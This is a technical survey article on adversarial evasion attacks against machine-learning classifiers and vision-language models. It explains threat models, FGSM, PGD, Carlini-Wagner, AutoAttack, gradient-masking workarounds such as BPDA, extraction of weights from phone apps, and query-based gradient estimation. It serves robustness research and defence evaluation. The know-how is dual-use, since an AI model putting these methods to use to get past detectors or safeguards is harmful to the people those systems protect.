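# Threat models and white-box assumptions in adversarial evasion attacks

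## What an evasion attack is and what a threat model states

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a spam filter lets it through, or someone might change the pixel values of a photograph, by amounts too small to notice, until an image classifier misidentifies the object. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

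Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image or the word counts of an email, and returns a label. Its output also depends on its parameters θ, the weights and biases, which number in the millions or more in a modern neural network. During training, the developer supplies examples with known labels y, uses a loss function L to measure how far the model's outputs are from those labels, and adjusts θ step by step to reduce the loss. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model is used on unlabelled inputs.

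Evasion happens at this later stage. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a perturbation δ, an amount to add to the input, such that

f(x + δ, θ) ≠ f(x, θ).

*Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2018) writes the condition this way and also requires that a reliable judge of the true class would still give x + δ its original label. Without that requirement, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and claim success.

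Poisoning is a different attack, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples and so corrupts the model's parameters θ. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input. An evasion attacker has no planted trigger and must exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

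### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two papers from the mid-2000s, by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, which showed that the linear classifiers in spam filters have adversarial examples. The modern form dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find such examples.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked support vector machines and small neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. They already distinguished two attackers. The attacker with perfect knowledge knows the feature representation, the type of classifier and the trained model. The attacker with limited knowledge knows the feature representation and the type of classifier, but has neither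 the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects other data from the same source, trains a surrogate (a stand-in for the target) and attacks that. If the target will return labels for inputs the attacker chooses, Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on those labels instead of the true ones, because the aim is to copy the target, including its mistakes.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, the researchers looked for the smallest change r, measured as straight-line distance, that makes f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel within its valid range. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of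 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the examples they had computed for one network on other networks, and reported that a "relatively large fraction" fooled those too, even when the second network was trained on a separate half of the training data. Between their two networks with hidden layers, which differed in width, the fraction was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. It was 100% on the network under direct attack and 0% for random noise of somewhat greater size. Separately trained networks therefore share some weaknesses, but in this early experiment the attack was much less effective without the target's own parameters.

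### The parts of a threat model

Calling a classifier "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe, and who moves last. Biggio and colleagues used three headings (goal, knowledge and capability), and much of the later literature uses the same ones. Observation and the order of moves should be listed separately because a defender can alter either one without affecting the attacker's goal or permitted changes.

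Attackers' goals differ in how specific the error must be. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, lists four goals: to lower the model's confidence without changing the label, to cause any wrong label, to cause one chosen wrong label, and to turn one chosen class into another chosen class. For example, an attacker with the second goal succeeds against a credit-scoring model if it classifies a low-risk borrower as either medium-risk or high-risk. An attack that aims for a chosen wrong label is called targeted, and one that accepts any wrong label is called untargeted. The success rate of one type is weak evidence about the other's, because an untargeted attack can succeed in more ways.

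Knowledge covers what the attacker has before the attack begins. Biggio and colleagues list the training set or part of it, the feature representation, the type of learning algorithm, and the trained model. They also include feedback from the classifier, which fits better under observation.

Then come the permitted changes. With no limit on δ the problem is trivial, so the usual threat model sets a perturbation budget ε and asks the attacker to

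maximise L(f(x + δ, θ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

He and colleagues call this a bounded attack. In an unbounded attack, the attacker instead looks for the smallest δ that produces an error, as Szegedy's group did. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. Three norms are common. The L0 norm counts how many input values changed, regardless of the amount. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

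An L∞ budget limits how much an attacker can change each colour value in an image. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and papers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale. A value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The same limit applies to every value, and the attacker can change them all at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures, has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by eight steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, although each value has moved by only about 3% of its range.

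A budget therefore can't be interpreted without its norm, scale and dataset. In *SoK*, a systematisation of what attackers in this literature know, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) note that the paper by Madry and colleagues on projected gradient descent, now a standard attack, allowed 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 but 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST. The MNIST budget is about 76 out of 255, more than nine times as large. When Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to rank published attacks that rely on a surrogate, they found one with an L∞ budget of 10/256, another with 8/256, a third that could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely and a fourth that gave no budget. They concluded that differences in budget probably accounted for part of the spread in the results.

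Norms also serve as a proxy for whether a person or a detection system would notice the change, which is harder to measure. This proxy is tolerable for images, but in other domains the limits come from the application. A spammer can change only so many words before the message no longer serves its purpose. Biggio and colleagues observe that removing content from PDF malware is not feasible, and that adding content can shift several features at once.

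Observation is what the attacker sees of the target while it runs. The attacker may see a score for every class, only the winning label, or nothing, and the number of queries may be limited. Vassilev's group treats query access as a capability, whereas Biggio's group had earlier put feedback under knowledge. Keeping observation separate from both capability and knowledge makes some attackers easier to describe. For example, an attacker may know every parameter of a model that makes a fresh random draw for each input, but never see the draw that determined a particular result.

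The last entry is the order of moves. Fenaux and Kerschbaum credit Gilmer and colleagues with bringing it into the study of adversarial examples, and they describe it as a game of the kind cryptographers use. The defender first trains a model. The attacker then uses whatever information the threat model grants to produce an altered input, tests it against a copy of the defender's detector, and tries again if the copy flags it. Finally, the defender runs the real detector and, if the input passes, the classifier. In this game, the defender classifies the input with the same model that existed when the attacker computed it. In practice, a defender can change the model in between. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary fails if the defender slightly adjusts the threshold, so they aimed for confident misclassification, which leaves a margin.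 Retraining is a much larger change, and it is less clear how much margin would be enough.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most papers summarize the threat model with one of three terms. Roughly, a white-box attacker knows everything about the target, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query it, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between. These labels cause problems when a reader tries to compare two papers.

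"Grey-box" is the least consistently used label. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a defence that detects or cleans adversarial inputs, uses it for an attacker who knows the underlying model but does not know that a defence is in place. For Grosse and colleagues, the grey-box attacker knows which algorithm the defender used but not the parameters. The first attacker can compute exact gradients of the undefended model, while the second cannot compute any gradient of the target and has to find a substitute. A defence that holds against one grey-box attacker could therefore easily fail against the other. Other papers include access to data in the definition. In *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021), the limited-knowledge attacker has partial knowledge of the features and the learning algorithm but lacks the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and the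 training data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes the attacker's knowledge of the training data, features, algorithm and trained parameters, and its grey-box attacker has only an approximation of each.

The NIST taxonomy defines white-box attacks in two ways. In their general account of attacker knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues require full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. They classify an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as grey-box. In their account of evasion, they require full knowledge of the architecture and parameters and do not mention data, so the same attacker counts as white-box. The second definition is more useful for evasion because an attacker with the architecture and parameters can compute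 every gradient without the training data.

The meaning of "black-box" also varies. Grosse and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who does not even know which algorithm the target uses. Madry and colleagues applied it to an attacker who works from an independently trained copy of the target. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's tally, that attacker lacks only the model's parameters, and has its architecture, its scores, the training data, the original training procedure and full awareness of the defence. In work on defences that depend on a secret key, such as a hidden permutation, "white-box" can describe an attacker who knows everything except the key.

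"Grey-box" is imprecise because it could refer to any of the many possible attackers between white-box and black-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort attacker knowledge into four categories (model, data, training and defence) and rank the items within each. One piece of information outranks another if the attacker can efficiently derive the second from the first. Scores outrank labels, since the label is just the class with the highest score, and the exact architecture outranks a list of candidates that contains it. Many pairs have no ranking, such as the training set and the defence's settings, because neither can be efficiently derived from the other. The possible attackers therefore form a branching structure rather than a single scale.

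Papers leave the category for defences blank more often than any other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish full awareness (the attacker knows the defence and its settings), partial awareness (the attacker knows the defence but not the settings of this particular instance) and knowing only a list of defences that might be in place. None of the 83 recent attack papers they collected used any information about a defence. "Partial awareness" naturally describes an attacker who knows a defence but not its secret key, and it is more informative than "white-box".

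Attackers can usefully be classified by what they can compute. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture, the trained parameters and any defence, and so can calculate gradients exactly. With query access, usually called black-box, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the parameters. For anything in between, it is safer to name what the attacker lacks, such as the parameters, the outcome of a random draw or a key, than to use a colour label. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it faces. Testers often start from white-box access because, as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) argues, it gives an upper bound on the damage, even though it is unlikely in practice.

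In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defender who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle must state exactly what is secret and assume that the attacker knows everything else. Applying the principle to a classifier requires deciding what could serve as the key. A cryptographic key is random and easy to replace. Trained parameters are a poor match because the training data shape what they compute, and replacing them requires retraining. A secret permutation or a fresh random draw is a closer match, but hiding it helps only to the extent that the attacker cannot find a useful gradient without it.

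## How a gradient attack works and what it presupposes

The strongest evasion attacks follow the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry for each input value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Training uses a different derivative of the same loss, with respect to the parameters. Side by side, the simplest forms of the two steps are:

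training: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(f(x, θ), y)

attack: x ← x + α ∇x L(f(x, θ), y)

Here η and α are step sizes. The developer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples, while the attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss without changing the parameters. Both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers, but the attacker continues past the first layer's weights to the input. Software that can train a network can therefore also be used to attack it, and each attack step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

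A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The predicted class is "+" if f is above 0 and "−" if not. At x = (1.0, 0.4) the hidden units are 1.6 and 1.4, so f = 0.2 and the class is "+". Both units are active, so near this point f = (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 2x₂. Its gradient with respect to the input is (1, −2), which comes entirely from the weights. The derivative of f with respect to the first unit's two weights is (1.0, 0.4), which is the input. In deeper networks the parameter gradient also depends on other layers' weights, but the input gradient always depends on the weights of every layer between input and output.

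An attacker who wants the class "−" has to lower f, which means decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker changes both by the full amount and reaches (0.9, 0.5). The hidden units are now 1.3 and 1.4, and f = −0.1, so the label flips. The other three ways of changing both values by 0.1 give f = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which leave the label at "+".

### The fast gradient sign method

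That single step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined as

x′ = x + ε sign(∇x L(f(x, θ), y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. This suits an L∞ budget, which lets the attacker move every value by ε at once.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from the linear case. If a model's score is w · x, the perturbation that raises it most without changing any input by more than ε is ε sign(w). The score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The rise therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when ε is fixed. In the two-unit example, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 matches the fall from 0.2 to −0.1. For a small colour image, the sum has thousands of terms. Goodfellow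 and colleagues argued on this basis that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

The method is exact for a linear classifier. On a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network the method is an approximation, because it treats the loss as linear near x. Even so, a step of the same size made a small network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. In the two-unit network the approximation is exact because both hidden units stay active throughout the step. If one had switched off partway, the gradient computed at the start would have been wrong for the rest of the step.

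### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual test of robustness. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
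2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the permitted region: return any value more than ε from its original to the edge of the budget, and any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest valid value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

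In the two-unit network, suppose the attacker starts from x itself with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. The first step reaches (0.96, 0.44), where f = 0.08. The second reaches (0.92, 0.48), where f = −0.04, so the label has flipped. A third step would reach (0.88, 0.52), which is outside the budget, so the projection would return the point to (0.9, 0.5).

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, so PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would do much better than PGD. Isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist, but they suggested that gradient methods would rarely find them.

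They also put the attack inside the training loop. In adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters that minimise the loss on inputs that PGD has already altered to maximise it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ, θ), y) ].

Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

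PGD works within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the unbounded problem that Szegedy's group had posed, which is to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. Requiring the classifier to output exactly t is hard to optimise directly, because a label jumps from one class to another with nothing in between. They replaced the requirement with a penalty:

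minimise ‖δ‖² + c · m(x + δ), where m(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax at the end of the network converts into probabilities. The margin m is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and zero or negative otherwise. κ sets how far the attacker wants t's logit to exceed the highest of the others. The constant c balances the attack's success against the size of the perturbation, and a binary search finds a value just large enough for the attack to succeed. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack searches over an unrestricted variable w and sets each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1).

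In the two-unit network, this kind of search moves along the gradient instead of its sign. The smallest change, by straight-line distance, that removes the "+" label is (−0.04, +0.08). Its length is about 0.089, compared with 0.141 for the sign step of 0.1.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 attack instances. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to a class and the loss that most classifiers train on, performed worst. It needed changes about three times as large as the best penalty did. They measured its average gradient at about one millionth around the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so a penalty weight c large enough to start the search was far too large later on. The choice of loss also mattered against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first. Distillation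 had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

The attacker must round the solution to whole pixel values, and rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests. Text is also discrete, but its units have no neighbouring values to round to. The attacker therefore uses the gradient with respect to the units' numerical representations to estimate which replacements would raise the loss most. The attacker then runs the model on the most promising replacements, because the estimate is reliable only for small changes and swapping a word is a large one.

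### AutoAttack

Running PGD requires choosing a step size, a loss, and the number of steps and restarts. A poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is, and a developer testing a new defence has little incentive to search for a better one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) fixed these choices in advance and combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The result is the model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

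Two components are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at scheduled points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled without a reduction in step size, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form this is

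DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The denominator is there because of a weakness in cross-entropy. A developer can multiply every logit by 1,000 without changing a single prediction, but the probability of the top class then comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The ratio is unaffected by such scaling.

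The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target class, using a linear approximation of that boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses the class scores to decide which to keep.

Croce and Hein ran the combination on 49 models without random components, mostly from papers proposing defences. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD left 89.48% of test images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy and 0.00% when it used the targeted ratio loss. Both attackers had the same parameters and budget, so the apparent robustness came entirely from the choice of loss.

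AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence being tested, and its designers recommended it as a minimum test. The adversarial examples it finds prove that a model with a low score is vulnerable, but a high score may only mean that none of its four standard attacks suited the model.

### Attacks on current vision-language models

The same methods work on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and generate text. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers called embeddings, which a language model processes alongside the prompt. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) computed gradients through the encoder alone, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models they attacked. For a targeted attack, they took 50 gradient steps to bring the altered image's embedding closer to that of a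 different image. For an untargeted attack, they pushed the embedding away from its starting point.

They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, paired at random for the targeted attack, so that the attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Another language model then judged whether the resulting description matched the target image or had departed from the original one. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the success rates were:

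| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can therefore easily make these models lose track of an image, but choosing what they describe instead is much harder. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes a longer, two-stage PGD attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, with a budget of 16/255 and 500 steps per stage. The first stage attacked the encoder, and the second attacked the full model using the desired caption. Only 38 of 200 images met both of the researchers' success criteria: a low enough loss in the first stage and the target word in the model's own output.

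Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose to an untargeted attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision as the models answered questions about images. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. The parameters of all the models in these three papers are public, so the white-box assumption holds for them.

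### What the procedure presupposes

Each line of the PGD algorithm depends on something a defender might be able to remove. The two-unit network at x = (1.0, 0.4) can illustrate most of the ways PGD can fail.

1. *The attacker has the trained parameters.* The architecture alone gives no direction. Suppose the attacker knows that the network has two ReLU units but wrongly believes that it adds them. The gradient of this guess is (3, 0), so the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.1 and leaves x₂ alone. At (0.9, 0.4) the real network gives f = 0.1, still "+". On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry's group kept 46% accuracy against attackers with its parameters and more than 64% against attackers without them. Such attackers usually compute gradients on a surrogate and count on transfer, or estimate them from queries.

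2. *The attacker knows the preprocessing.* Suppose the defender rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before the network sees it. An attacker unaware of this takes a sign step of 0.07 and reaches (0.93, 0.47), where the bare network gives f = −0.01. Rounding returns the input to (1.0, 0.4), and the attack has achieved nothing.

3. *Every operation between the input and the loss has a usable derivative.* Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path, so a zero at an operation that the whole input passes through makes the entire input gradient zero. Rounding is such an operation. Its output is flat except at the points where it jumps, so even an attacker who knows about the rounding gets no direction from the exact derivative.

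4. *The parameters stay the same between crafting and use.* Suppose retraining changes the second unit's weight on x₂ from 1 to 0.7. The original input is still "+", with f = 0.32. The adversarial example (0.9, 0.5) now gives f = 0.05 and is "+" as well. Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner objective builds in some margin against such shifts.

5. *The same input leads to the same computation.* PGD accumulates many small steps on the understanding that they all climb the same slope. If the model makes a fresh random draw at each query, every gradient belongs to a slightly different function, and yet another one judges the final input. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision-language models based on random paraphrasing, makes this point about its own evaluation: an attacker who differentiates through one sampled version may be poorly matched to the defence. The usual response is to average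 the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

6. *The loss tracks the attacker's goal.* Cross-entropy can fail here by going flat. A loss can also improve without bringing the attacker the intended result. In *Corrupted but Correct*, the attack on nine images reached the researchers' threshold for a good match at the vision encoder, but the target word never appeared in the model's output. The attacker had optimised the embedding successfully, and the embedding was not quite what mattered.

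White-box access gives the attacker the model's parameters and preprocessing, but the defender can still retrain the model or draw new random numbers after the attacker has finished. The quality of the derivative and the loss depends partly on the attacker's skill, because an attacker with full knowledge can often replace a poor derivative or loss with a better one.

### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

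A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves an attack without useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. The two-unit network has the same problem in one region, even without a defence. At x = (−0.1, 0) both hidden units are switched off, so f = 0, the class is "−" and the gradient is (0, 0). FGSM can't move from there, although the point (0, −0.1) lies within a budget of 0.1 and gives f = 0.1, which is class "+". One sixteenth of the permitted square around x is "+", so an attacker picking points at random would probably find one within a dozen or so tries.

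Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design obfuscates gradients and grouped the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary with random draws at test time. Exploding and vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs a long iterative computation, such as an optimisation that cleans the image, and the product of many derivatives becomes extremely large or close to zero.

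They also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. With no limit on the perturbation, for instance, the attacker could turn any image into any other, so success should be 100%. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 89.48% under cross-entropy has the second symptom, since Square Attack, which uses no gradients, brought it down to 35.82%. The last symptom appears in the targeted results of Zini and colleagues on Phi-3.5-Vision, where success was 2.0% at a budget of 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.20. An attack that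 gains nothing from a fourfold budget may be stuck, though they read the low figures as a sign that the model is highly robust. Trying a different loss or a gradient through the whole model would be a sensible check before attributing the low figures to the architecture.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the simplest case, the defender places a preprocessor p in front of the classifier, so that the model computes f(p(x)). Most such preprocessors aim to remove the perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable, which means that p(x) is close to x. The derivative of p is then roughly that of a function that returns its input unchanged, namely 1. The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass and pretends on the backward pass that it isn't there:

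∇x f(p(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at p(x).

Suppose the attack targets the two-unit network with rounding to multiples of 0.2, using a budget of 0.12 and steps of 0.04. The rounded input is initially (1.0, 0.4), where the gradient of f is (1, −2), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The input is (0.96, 0.44) after one step and (0.92, 0.48) after two, and both round back to (1.0, 0.4). The output has not changed, but the approximate gradient still points the same way. The third step reaches (0.88, 0.52), which rounds to (0.8, 0.6), where f = −0.4. The label flips by a wider margin than it would have without rounding.

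BPDA also works on operations in the middle of a network and on ones that change their input a great deal. The attacker needs a smooth function that behaves roughly like the operation, and uses that function's derivative on the backward pass only. In the cases Athalye's group tried, using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimising against the wrong model. The approximate gradients are slightly off at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

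*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) tests the simple version of BPDA against six earlier preprocessing defences. After 50 rounds, the classifier's accuracy was less than 5% with five of the defences and about 40% with the sixth. The paper proposes random transformations that move the image further from the original, so that p(x) is no longer close to x and treating the two as equal is no longer justified. This defeats the simple version, but it is less clear that it defeats an attacker who picks a better substitute than "no change" and averages over the random draws.

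Long loops require a different method. If the defence uses a long loop to project every image onto a set of "clean" images, the attacker can write the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the projection leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z and never has to differentiate through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which were claimed, without a formal proof, to be robust to white-box attack. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model stated in each paper. One of the two that did not rely on masking was the adversarial training of Mądry's group, which retained 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack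 on a network trained in that way, at nearly the same budget, and its accuracy was still 44%.

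## What attackers can obtain, and what replaces the gradient

PGD needs the target's parameters, and many developers publish their models' parameters. An attacker can download an open-weight model, compute exact gradients on it, and submit the altered input to any service that runs the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

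Parameters can also leak. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum.

A model that runs on a phone has to be delivered to it, often as a file inside the app. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device models did not protect them at all. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling such models, the same study found that 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. Together, these figures suggest that models could be obtained from about four fifths of the apps that contained them. A later study, summarised in the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), covered more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app package worked for about 49% of models. Reading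 them from memory or from side channels (physical traces such as timing or power use) worked on a test bench but often failed on real apps.

Other models stay on the developer's servers, and the attacker sees only the scores or labels that the interface returns, if it returns any.

### What practitioners and real attackers do

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% gave third parties access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. The share rose to 34.6% if model access was not required. A quarter reported no outside access to data, model, queries or outputs.

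The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
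| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – |

Most of the attacks were therefore designed for a limit that few practitioners set. They would still work wherever queries are unlimited, so the mismatch matters mainly for systems that allow fewer than 100 queries. The survey participants were volunteers, and about a fifth skipped this question. Their answers also describe access by outsiders, so the survey probably understates what an employee or a client could do.

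In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined whether attackers outside research use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to look for phishing websites. The detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

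Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems add further obstacles. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past every layer. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries.

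This is good evidence that low-effort methods often suffice, but weaker evidence that nobody computes gradients, since a successful evasion may never be noticed or reported. Apruzzese's group accept that they cannot prove the second claim. Later papers mostly repeat it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites the group's work for the absence of any confirmed case. Published "real-world" attacks are also inconclusive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research non-profit, and noted that academics had staged some of them without malicious intent.

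Apruzzese's group conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Its value depends on what those attackers can do without the model's parameters.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can compute the loss at any input, and two nearby values of the loss give a slope. This is the method of finite differences:

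∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only the i-th input value and h is a small step. In the two-unit network from the previous section, the attacker can apply the formula directly to the score f. At x = (1.0, 0.4) with h = 0.01, moving x₁ up and down gives scores of 0.21 and 0.19, a slope of 1. Doing the same to x₂ gives 0.18 and 0.22, a slope of −2. Four queries have recovered the gradient (1, −2) without any access to the weights.

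Finite differences require many queries because they need two for each input value. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a 50-step PGD attack takes more than 300,000. At most one in six of the practitioners in the survey reported a query limit that high. Finite differences also need precise and repeatable outputs. If the interface rounds its scores, h has to be large enough for the change to show, and if the model draws random numbers at each query, the noise can be larger than the difference being measured.

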